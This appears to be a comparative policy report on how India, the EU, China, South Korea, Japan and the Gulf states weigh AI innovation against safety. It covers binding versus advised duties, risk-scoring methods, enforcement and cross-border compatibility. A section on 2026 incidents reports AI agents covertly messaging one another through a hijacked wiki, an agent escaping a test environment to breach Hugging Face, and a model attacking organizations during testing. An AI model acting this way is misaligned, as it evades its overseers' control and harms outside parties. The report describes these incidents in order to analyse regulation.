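| Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

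The guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* argues that "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary, because legislators also added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. The point about the bans is fair, but the literacy duty was already in force, and it now requires less of companies.

The delay could also have permanent effects. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new start date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Most AI companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to argue that each update is minor.

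Other changes affect narrower groups:

- Legislators moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028.
- Small and medium-sized companies, rather than only the very smallest, can use a simpler quality management system.
- The definition of a safety component no longer covers functions that merely add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people or property.

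However, the Commission's AI Office gained detailed powers to inspect and fine companies, and it will supervise more of the products they build on their own general-purpose models.

The EU's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, which also weakens a common comparison between India and the EU. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told Krishnan that a start-up in Bengaluru could launch an AI system for approving loans faster than the EU's mandatory rules would allow. He had the high-risk rules in mind. Until they take effect, data protection and banking law will still apply in both places.

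### China, South Korea and Japan

China's official formula gives development and security equal weight. It appears in the 2023 measures on generative AI, together with a promise of "inclusive and prudent" supervision. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the formula covers a faulty medical chatbot as well as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

Officials softened those measures during drafting, much as India's committee did. The April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee accurate training data. The final version, issued three months later, requires them to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempts systems that they don't offer to the public. Officials did not relax the rules on political content. A company must still satisfy the authorities before launching a public chatbot that could sway opinion, so the developer carries the burden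 of proof there, even though the formula implies equal weight.

South Korea pairs innovation and caution in the title of its law, the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The law, in force since 22 January 2026, supports data centres and research. It also sets duties for generative AI and for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company could treat as a small business expense, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

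Japan leans furthest towards promotion. In May 2025, its parliament passed a law on AI research and use that created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, advise the companies involved and publish its findings. Companies must try to cooperate, but the law sets no fines. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and product safety still apply.

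| Jurisdiction | How the text relates the two aims | Who must produce evidence about a doubtful product |
|---|---|---|
| India | Innovation first, other things being equal | Usually the regulator, on the loose reading |
| European Union | Side by side, with the balance set by risk category | The developer if the product is high-risk, once those duties apply |
| China | Equal weight | The developer, for public services that can sway opinion |
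| South Korea | Development and trust together | The developer if the product is high-impact, under the threat of a small fine |
| Japan | Promotion, with attention to risks | The government, after a problem appears |

A framework's wording is thus a weak guide to the burden of proof companies face. The EU, China and South Korea all put growth and protection side by side, but they place very different demands on a company that wants to release a doubtful product.

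### Why the rules became softer

Other governments moved in the same direction as India and the EU. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 (the Indian committee's survey of foreign laws still listed it as under review ten months later), and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025. Observers have offered several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

The EU's official reason for relaxing its AI rules is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. This explains the postponement of the high-risk duties well, because the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline and a company can't easily prove that a system is accurate enough without a standard for accuracy. It doesn't explain why legislators weakened the literacy duty, which needs no technical standard.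 In India, USISPF noted that the IT ministry lacked the capacity for the work that the draft assigned to it. A shortage of staff is a good reason to start with a few important rules, but also to hire more people.

Competitiveness explains more of the details. In his 2024 report to the Commission, Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's lag in technology, and the Omnibus gives relief to small and medium-sized firms and to "small mid-caps", the next size up. India's committee made growth the primary goal "at this stage". Governments have admitted this motive, so it is the best documented of the explanations, but that doesn't show whether softer rules will produce growth.

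The argument that lobbying influenced these frameworks rests largely on timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause. Four months later it proposed to delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months, but the duties on general-purpose models had already begun on schedule. Lobbying therefore probably helped where the Commission also had a practical problem to solve. The evidence for India is weaker. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft, including some from industry associations, but the final guidelines don't link specific changes to specific submissions.

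American pressure on Europe was probably not decisive. Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. If the EU had been yielding to this pressure, it should have dropped the duties on general-purpose models first, because they fall most heavily on American developers. It kept them and strengthened the office that enforces them.

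Officials may also sincerely believe that early rules do harm. In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma that a new technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown. India's position has swung between waiting and regulating early. According to Carnegie India (2024), the government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering an AI law, at about the time its IT ministry was planning to regulate high-risk systems.

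If the judgment is sincere, governments should tighten the rules when evidence of harm appears, and to some extent they have. India introduced binding rules on deepfakes in February 2026, and the EU's new bans followed an outcry over sexualized images that users had made with the chatbot Grok. In both cases the victims were easy to identify. They are harder to identify when a hiring tool rejects slightly too many women, and the EU delayed its rules on such tools in the same law that banned nudifier apps.

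India's committee wants to collect evidence systematically in a national database of AI incidents. It expects some voluntary measures to become compulsory "as the industry matures", but it did not specify how many incidents, or what type, would trigger the change. Companies would report their own failures voluntarily, so the database could stay nearly empty while people come to harm. An official applying the priority clause could then mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

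## Which safety requirements are kept, weakened or left out

Governments adopt or drop safety requirements individually. India kept AI incident reporting voluntary in its November 2025 guidelines but made labels on AI-made content compulsory three months later. The table below compares how five jurisdictions treated the eight safety requirements in late 2026.

"Binding" means a rule in force requires a class of companies to act. "Advised" means the requirement appears only in soft law. "Delayed" means legislators have passed it with a later start date. "Absent" means no general AI text contains it. The table leaves out rules for single industries, such as medical devices. A duty to report only hacks or data leaks counts as cybersecurity, because an AI system can do harm without either.

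| Requirement | Saudi Arabia | UAE | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Advised: 2023 ethics principles | Advised: 2022 guidelines | Binding for public generative AI that can sway opinion: 2023 measures | Advised: 2025 guidelines | Binding for the most capable models: AI Act, Article 55. Delayed for high-risk systems |
| Outside audit | Absent: organizations assess themselves | Advised for critical decisions: 2022 guidelines | Binding for the same services: official review before release | Advised: 2025 guidelines | Advised for the most capable models: code of practice. Delayed for some high-risk systems |
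| Incident reporting | Advised: 2026 risk framework | Absent | Binding for illegal output: 2023 measures, Article 14 | Advised: voluntary database in the 2025 guidelines | Binding for the most capable models: Article 55. Delayed for high-risk systems |
| Cybersecurity | Binding for personal data: data protection law | Binding for personal data: 2021 data law | Binding: Cybersecurity Law | Binding: 2022 directions from the national cyber agency | Binding for the most capable models: Article 55. Delayed for high-risk systems |
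| Human oversight | Advised: 2023 ethics principles | Advised: 2024 charter | Advised: 2021 ethical norms | Advised: 2025 guidelines | Delayed: Article 14 |
| Redress for those affected | Binding for misuse of personal data: data protection law | Binding for automated decisions: 2021 data law | Binding for automated decisions: 2021 personal information law | Binding for online platforms: 2021 IT Rules | Binding for automated decisions: General Data Protection Regulation |
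| Content labelling | Advised: deepfake guidelines | Advised: Dubai's 2025 icons | Binding: 2025 labelling rules | Binding for online platforms: 2026 IT Rules | Binding: Article 50 |
| Limits tied to severe risks | Advised: 2026 risk framework | Absent | Advised: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Advised: 2025 guidelines | Binding for the most capable models: Article 55 |

The EU's "most capable models" are general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Only a few companies build such models.

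Other binding entries are also narrower than they look. China's 2023 measures don't apply to a model that only a bank's own staff use. The UAE's 2021 data law gives people a right to have a person review an automated decision, but companies don't have to comply until six months after the government issues detailed regulations, which it still had not done in 2025.

All five jurisdictions endorse human oversight, but none yet requires it across a broad range of AI systems. Although oversight is easy to promise, an inspector can't readily tell whether the employee who approved a system's output had read it.

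### A hypothesis and what would refute it

Self-interest might explain much of the table. If so, a safety requirement is kept when it also serves the state or domestic industry, and weakened when it burdens domestic firms or lets outsiders inspect them. Cybersecurity protects government networks and brings customers to local security companies. Labels help officials trace fake videos, and data protection can bring business to local data centres. An outside audit, by contrast, exposes the weaknesses of a national champion. Testing can delay a launch, and disclosing an incident can drive away customers.

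If the hypothesis is right, the useful requirements (cybersecurity and labelling) should be binding more often than the burdensome ones (testing, outside audit and incident reporting). The other three requirements don't clearly fit either group, so the count excludes them. The hypothesis would be refuted if the burdensome requirements were binding as often as the useful ones, or if governments that cut back their rules usually cut the useful ones first.

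The first comparison supports the hypothesis. Cybersecurity and labelling are binding in 8 of 10 cells, while the three burdensome requirements are binding in 5 of 15. The hypothesis therefore fits 18 of the 25 cells, counting those 8 and the 10 where a burdensome requirement is not binding.

Three of the seven cases that do not fit the hypothesis are Chinese. The Chinese government requires testing before release, even though this burdens Chinese companies most, because few foreign models are on the Chinese market. Officials also review each publicly available service that could sway opinion. This counts as outside review here because the officials are independent of the company, though not of the state. The tests cover political content, so they both serve the state and burden domestic firms, and the hypothesis gives opposite predictions for such a case. Its defenders could plausibly add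 that state aims outweigh business costs, but they would be adjusting the hypothesis to fit a result they had already seen.

The EU cells for testing and incident reporting, which cover the most capable models, don't fit the hypothesis and should count against it. France, Germany and Italy had tried to protect Mistral from strict duties on foundation models, and the EU adopted duties for general-purpose models anyway. This weakens the possible defence that the duties hardly burden European firms because most of the most capable models are American.

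The Gulf's labelling rules are the remaining cases that don't fit the pattern. Gulf governments have as much use for traceable videos as China's does, but neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has a general labelling requirement. According to CMS, Saudi deepfake guidelines recommend watermarks and consent. In 2025 Dubai introduced icons that show how much people and machines each contributed to a publication, but private publishers don't have to use them. Saudi Arabia's draft AI policy would make watermarks compulsory, which fits the pattern, but it would also require high-risk systems to be tested before release, which doesn't.

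Redress is not included in the count, but it fits the hypothesis poorly. It costs domestic firms money and does little for the state, yet some form of it is binding in all five jurisdictions. It has probably survived because legislators put it in data protection and platform laws, where it attracted less attention than it would have in an AI law.

### A simpler explanation

A much cruder rule, which ignores governments' aims, fits the table slightly better. Under this rule, China and the EU make every one of these requirements binding and the other three governments make none binding. It fits 20 of the 25 cells. China and the EU have AI rules with legal force, while the Gulf states and India mostly rely on soft law for AI and on older laws for everything else.

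*AI Governance in the GCC States* calls the Gulf states' approach "soft regulation". By January 2025, all six states had endorsed UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. Only three of their six strategies name safety as a principle.

The two-cell lead means little, because one judgement about the table can change several cells. If reports of hacks and data leaks counted as incident reporting, the entries for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and India would become binding. The burdensome requirements would then be binding in 8 of 15 cells, much closer to the 8 of 10 for the useful ones. The hypothesis would fit 15 cells and the cruder rule would fit 17. Governments also copy one another, so the 25 cells provide less information than 25 independent decisions.

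Another reason the cybersecurity row is weak evidence is that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, China and India all took their cybersecurity duties from laws on data or computer networks. The hypothesis is about what happens to safety duties when they share a text with economic aims, but these duties did not depend on what drafters kept in an AI ethics text.

Changes over time are a better test, because they show what a government gave up when it came under pressure.

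- The EU postponed testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, but its labelling duties began in August 2026, with a grace period of only four months for marking by systems already on sale.
- India withdrew its 2024 demand that platforms seek permission before releasing under-tested models, and later made labels compulsory.
- China relaxed its draft rule on accurate training data and kept its rules on political content.

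These three cases fit the hypothesis, but two others don't. The EU decided to keep incident reporting for the most capable models, and the Saudi draft would add testing duties even though the government badly wants AI investment. The hypothesis is therefore a fairly good description of which duties governments cut, but a much weaker one of which duties they adopt.

### Saudi Arabia's scale from 1 to 16

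Saudi Arabia's main new safety text, the National AI Risk Management Framework, is a method rather than a rule. The law firm Gowling WLG dates its publication to April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* gives 14 July as the date of adoption, and the public launch followed in September.

An organization that uses the method begins by describing the system, its data and the points at which a person must check it. It then sorts the risks into seven categories:

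1. Bias, discrimination and harm, including hate speech.
2. Privacy and security.
3. Misinformation.
4. Harmful use, such as fraud, spying or cyberattacks.
5. Human-machine interaction, including excessive trust and loss of human control.
6. Social, economic and environmental effects, including job losses.
7. Safety and limitations, including systems that do things they were not meant to do and risks from several systems working together.

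Loss of human control is in the same category as relying too heavily on a chatbot. The two are related, since people who trust a system too much stop supervising it. But a user can correct their own overreliance, and may be unable to do anything about a loss of control.

Next, the organization rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, and multiplies the two.

| Chance of harm in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Catastrophic (4) |
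|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: under 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlikely: 1–10% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Likely: 10–50% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Near-certain: 50% or more (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Scores of 1 and 2 are low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic. The organization can then avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it by contract or insurance, or accept it. After rating the remaining risk, the organization decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system, and continues to monitor it in use.

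The scale gives managers and regulators a common vocabulary, which is useful in a country where many organizations are assessing AI for the first time. It works badly for severe risks because it multiplies a rank for likelihood by a rank for impact, which treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a minor nuisance. A catastrophe with a 0.9 percent chance of happening this year scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain to occur. A catastrophe with a 40 percent chance scores 12, which is rated only "high". SDAIA could fix this by requiring a separate decision on any risk with a catastrophic impact, whatever its likelihood.

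The score also omits uncertainty about how the model will behave, which SDAIA included in its own definition of risk alongside likelihood and severity. Two hospitals might both judge a fault in a diagnostic system to be "unlikely", one after testing the system on 10,000 patients and the other after testing it on ten. The system would get the same score in both hospitals.

An appendix applies the method to a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft memos, meeting summaries and internal reports. A person reviews every draft, the model runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may not enter sensitive or classified information. SDAIA identifies eight risks in this limited use and rates them all as medium.

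Checking a memo-writing tool for eight risks is a good habit, but if all eight get the same rating, the agency can't use the ratings to decide which risk to deal with first. Rating each risk separately can also obscure the combined risk. If eight independent risks each had a 5 percent chance of causing harm in a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent.

Gowling WLG notes that the framework sets no performance benchmarks and no rules for testing models. But Digital Policy Alert classifies it as a "testing requirement", and the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a notice for American exporters, describes it as a draft with compliance requirements. Gowling WLG's account is more detailed than the other two and supports the "advised" entries in the table, though the firm expects the framework to influence later enforcement and liability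 decisions.

Cybersecurity may soon get more specific guidance. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) covers governance, defence, resilience and third parties. Its glossary includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI system reads.

### Severe risks in China's framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the new version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI. The risks covered by the framework include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control.

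The concern with open-source models is notable because China's industrial policy depends on them, and Chinese companies release many of the world's best open models. A developer can't recall a published model or stop strangers from removing its safeguards. A committee that cared only about promoting Chinese AI would have had good reason to leave this risk out.

The framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standards project SESEC, the grade depends on where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A weak model that serves hundreds of millions of people could therefore get a higher grade than a stronger one used in a single laboratory. Unlike the Saudi method, this one directly includes the system's capability in the grade.

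None of this binds companies. SESEC expects new national and industry standards to follow, including one on classifying and grading AI applications, and Chinese regulators often turn such standards into conditions for approval. For now, the tests that a company must pass before release focus on illegal content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights. A model could pass them all and still give expert help to someone making a pathogen. Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis is that China strictly controls what chatbots may say about the Communist Party but only issues non-binding guidance on dangers that its own experts consider extremely serious.

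### The EU code of practice

The EU's duties on severe risks are binding, but Article 55 of the AI Act describes them in a few lines. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a procedure for meeting these duties.

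1. The developer writes a framework that sets out how it will judge risks and what level it will accept.
2. It assesses each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must not release the model in that form.
4. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, the assessment and the safeguards.
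5. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code of practice's security measures. These include blocking unauthorized network access, guarding against insiders and protecting unreleased models' parameters, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

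The code's main weakness is that developers set their own limit for acceptable risk. Officials can challenge a careless limit, but the developers will often know the model better than they do. But a fixed legal threshold could be out of date within months, and the AI Office can hold a company to its written limit.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can also show compliance in other ways. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

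### What national safety institutes can test

Officials can judge a developer's report properly only if they, or someone they trust, can test the model. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to run such tests, but the institutes have very different levels of access. Anyone can test an open model or query a closed one through its public interface. Testing a closed model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

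India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through universities and other research bodies. According to the Press Information Bureau, the drafting committee wanted the institute to do research, draft standards, develop metrics, benchmarks and testing methods, and advise regulators and companies. The committee also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources. None of these tasks includes the power to demand a model or block a release.

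The institute can therefore test open models from Sarvam or Alibaba thoroughly, and check how a closed American chatbot answers questions in Telugu, but it can't make the chatbot's developer hand over an unreleased version. India could get such access more easily from its own companies, because the IndiaAI Mission supplies developers with public money and chips and could ask for a test before release in return. The government is reluctant to require such tests by law.

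The Gulf has no obvious equivalent of an AI safety institute. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and India were not among the ten founding members of the international network of these institutes in November 2024. Riyadh hosts a UNESCO-affiliated centre for AI research and ethics, but that role gives it no right to inspect a company's model. Under the Saudi draft policy, SDAIA would receive developers' test results for high-risk systems, and it would need specialists who could judge the quality of the tests. Abu Dhabi's universities and laboratories already build language models, so the UAE has people with the skills to test them, but the testers would have to be independent of the teams whose models they examined.

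China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together existing universities and laboratories, while the Cyberspace Administration decides which services reach the public. The EU's AI Office has its own legal powers, which the European Commission says include requesting information, accessing models to evaluate them, ordering measures to reduce risks, and restricting the sale of models or recalling them.

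### Two incidents in 2026

For two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's leadership had known for weeks before speaking publicly.

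Testing before release might well have missed behaviour that played out over two months. Outside scrutiny mattered more, because outsiders noticed the behaviour. Incident reporting worked poorly. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when it arrived, so it is unclear whether the company reported "without undue delay", as the law requires.

The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki posts, so none of these deadlines clearly applied. This gap matters because incidents without victims let people learn from a failure without anyone being harmed. A deadline for reporting any case in which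 agents escape their permitted environment would close the gap.

In the other incident, in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. According to Soares, experts said it illustrated both loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

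In both companies' cases the harm happened during testing, so a rule that only required tests before release would not have prevented it. Developers needed secure test environments and limits on severe risks that applied during development. The security measures in the EU's code mainly prevent model theft, but these cases required measures to keep agents inside the test environment.

It isn't clear that any of the five jurisdictions had a binding AI rule that covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models placed on the market. The Act also exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess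 risks during internal research, a reading that legal experts had questioned in October. China's measures cover services for the public. Saudi Arabia's framework covers developers, and its seventh category includes systems that do things they were not meant to do, but the framework is voluntary.

India has no binding duty to report an AI system's misbehaviour as such, but its older cybersecurity rules cover some AI incidents. Since 2022, companies have had to report listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to the national response agency within six hours. If Hugging Face had been an Indian company, it would have had to report the attack.

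### What officials have enforced

The EU's AI Office could not punish developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. It can now seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its powers if those aren't enough.

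After the incidents, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In early December, Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

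The reporting duty is also proving hard to apply. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible, because a company that fears punishment for every report will look less hard for incidents.

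Staff numbers limit what the AI Office can do. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 employees, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, if the EU's 2027 budget allows. The Office will also receive serious incident reports about many products that companies build on their own models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A laboratory's employees may be the Office's best source of information about incidents inside it.

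Older laws have sometimes let officials act sooner than they could under the AI Act. The Commission used the Digital Services Act to start investigating X in January 2026, after the company's Grok chatbot had produced sexualized images (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Act's ban on such tools began eleven months later.

China reports the largest enforcement numbers. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content and penalized about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included "undressing" apps, unregistered services and missing labels. The totals show that officials enforce the rules on content and registration, but they don't measure how much harm was prevented or separate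 the protection of victims from ordinary censorship.

Saudi Arabia's figures are smaller and concern personal data. Over a year, SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions on violations of the data protection law, Okaz reported. Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, calls 2025 a turning point for the regulator. The law allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) reports that organizations in several sectors are receiving notifications, investigations and indictments.

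A later Okaz report on further penalties lists marketing without consent, weak security measures, and failure to tell SDAIA about a data leak within 72 hours. The hypothesis predicts that governments will neglect incident disclosure, so the penalties for not reporting leaks are a counterexample, especially since SDAIA also promotes Saudi AI. They show that a government can enforce disclosure once a law sets a deadline and a fine. Saudi Arabia has set no deadline or fine for reporting an AI system that gives patients dangerous advice if no data is leaked.

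India can't produce comparable figures for AI, because its guidelines carry no penalties and most duties under its data protection law don't begin until May 2027. It is unclear whether the UAE has penalized anyone under its 2021 data law.

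## How compatible the national frameworks are across borders

A company that sells a hiring tool in several countries needs to know how much of the work it does for one regulator will count with the next. That depends on how far the governments agree, which they can do at four levels:

1. On principles, both hold that hiring software should be fair.
2. On requirements, both oblige the supplier to look for bias before selling the tool.
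3. On tests, both measure bias in the same way and set the same pass mark.
4. On certificates, each accepts a result from the other country.

National frameworks tend to agree more on principles than on how to implement and enforce them. The Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of states that includes Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan, found in a report that its members widely acknowledge the international principles but implement and enforce them to different degrees.

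Two regulators that both require hiring tools to be fair can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool if they test fairness differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 32 of the women. Under guidelines that American agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of discrimination. The women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's, so the tool passes. Another regulator might compare how often the tool shortlists well-qualified men and women. If 50 applicants of each sex are well qualified, and the tool shortlists 38 of those men and 25 of those women, the rates are 76 percent and 50 percent. A regulator that allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points would fail the tool.

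Two regulators may use the same test but each require that it be run in their own country. They may distrust foreign laboratories or want to give domestic ones more work, and the rule would look the same in either case.

### How many duties two countries share

Suppose the Toronto company now sells software that ranks job applicants, South Korea and the EU both put the tool in their stricter class, and the company is too small to need a representative in Seoul. In South Korea, the classification can depend on how far a person is involved in the final decision. The table compares the company's duties under South Korea's AI law and the EU's postponed high-risk rules. It leaves out employers' duties and duties that only require a company to make an effort.

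| Supplier's duty | South Korea (A) | EU (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Yes | Yes |
| Keep documents on safety measures | Yes | Yes |
| Make human oversight possible | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how to understand the results | Yes | Yes |
| Draw up a plan to protect users | Yes | No |
| Tell users in advance that the service uses AI | Yes | No; employers must tell applicants |
| Check training data for bias | No | Yes |
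| Build in automatic logs | No | Yes |
| Achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity | No | Yes |
| Run a quality management system | No | Yes |
| Declare conformity and add the CE mark | No | Yes |
| Register the system | No | Yes |
| Monitor it after sale and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Appoint a local representative | No | Yes |

Set A contains 6 duties, set B contains 12, and 4 are in both, which makes 14 distinct duties in all. The shared fraction is

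|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4/14, or about 29 percent.

A supplier that already complies in South Korea must meet 8 EU duties that South Korea does not impose, while one that complies in the EU first has only 2 extra duties in South Korea. The shared fraction doesn't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. A company that expects to sell in both places therefore has a reason to design for the EU from the start.

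This count is only an illustration and does not measure the two laws. If the Korean and European duties to explain results differ too much to count as one duty, the fraction falls to 3/15, or 20 percent. If instead a plan to protect users counts as part of European monitoring after sale, the fraction rises to 5/13, or 38 percent. The count also weights each duty equally, although a declaration of conformity may take an afternoon once the other work is finished, and a proper check of the training data may take months.

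South Korea's and the EU's AI principles overlap almost completely because both adhere to the OECD's principles, but there is no overlap in their certificates. The EU lets suppliers of hiring tools check and declare their own compliance, so there is no official European certificate for these tools that a Korean regulator could accept.

### Tools for making rules compatible

| Tool | What it achieves | Where a local rule can block it |
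|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization | One certificate that customers in many countries understand | A regulator that approves each system, as SDAIA would under its draft policy, still needs test results |
| ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk | A common method and vocabulary | A national scoring method may call for a second assessment |
| Crosswalk | Less time spent matching documents to requirements | A licence or compulsory local test remains compulsory |
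| EU conformity assessment | One procedure for all 27 member states | A supplier outside the EU must appoint a representative there |
| Mutual recognition | No second test | A scheme may be open only to locally licensed companies, as with Dubai's AI Seal |
| Remote audit | No second auditor | Limits on sending data abroad |
| Shared incident data | One country can learn from another's failures | Secrecy laws and limits on sending data abroad |

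The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, audit themselves and correct failures. An independent body can then certify them. The certificate covers how an organization manages AI, not its products, so a certified company could still sell a hiring tool that overlooks qualified women. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general risk management standard to AI, and companies can't be certified against it.

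Governments have long favoured this kind of standard. The OECD asks them in its Recommendation to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards" for interoperable AI. But a company that meets ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't automatically satisfy the EU's AI Act. It is legally presumed to comply only if it meets standards that European bodies write for the Act and the Commission accepts. One reason the Europeans write their own is that an organization using ISO/IEC 42001 can largely set its own objectives and decide which risks it will tolerate, while the Act concerns risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

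The best-known crosswalk is a table that the US and Singaporean governments published in October 2023 to match two voluntary frameworks. AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If the Toronto company has recorded its fairness tests for AI Verify, it can look up which parts of the NIST framework those records support. It can't use the table to judge whether a ratio of 0.8 is good enough, because NIST sets no pass mark.

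Mutual recognition goes furthest and is the hardest to achieve. Under the AI Act, a laboratory outside the EU can do the work of an EU-approved body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The EU has recognition agreements with several countries for products such as radio equipment, but they weren't written to cover the Act's requirements. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States covered electrical safety, but the EU suspended that part because the American workplace safety agency wouldn't give up its control over European laboratories.

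A narrower scheme has worked better. Singapore gives smart home devices a cybersecurity label with up to four stars, and since 2021 it has agreed with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognize one another's labels. The countries chose a simple class of product and built their checks on similar technical standards. AI regulators could begin with something similarly small, such as a shared test of whether a chatbot reveals its users' personal data. The University of Cambridge Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) similarly argues for cooperation in particular fields, including cybersecurity and health care, before comprehensive agreement on broad principles.

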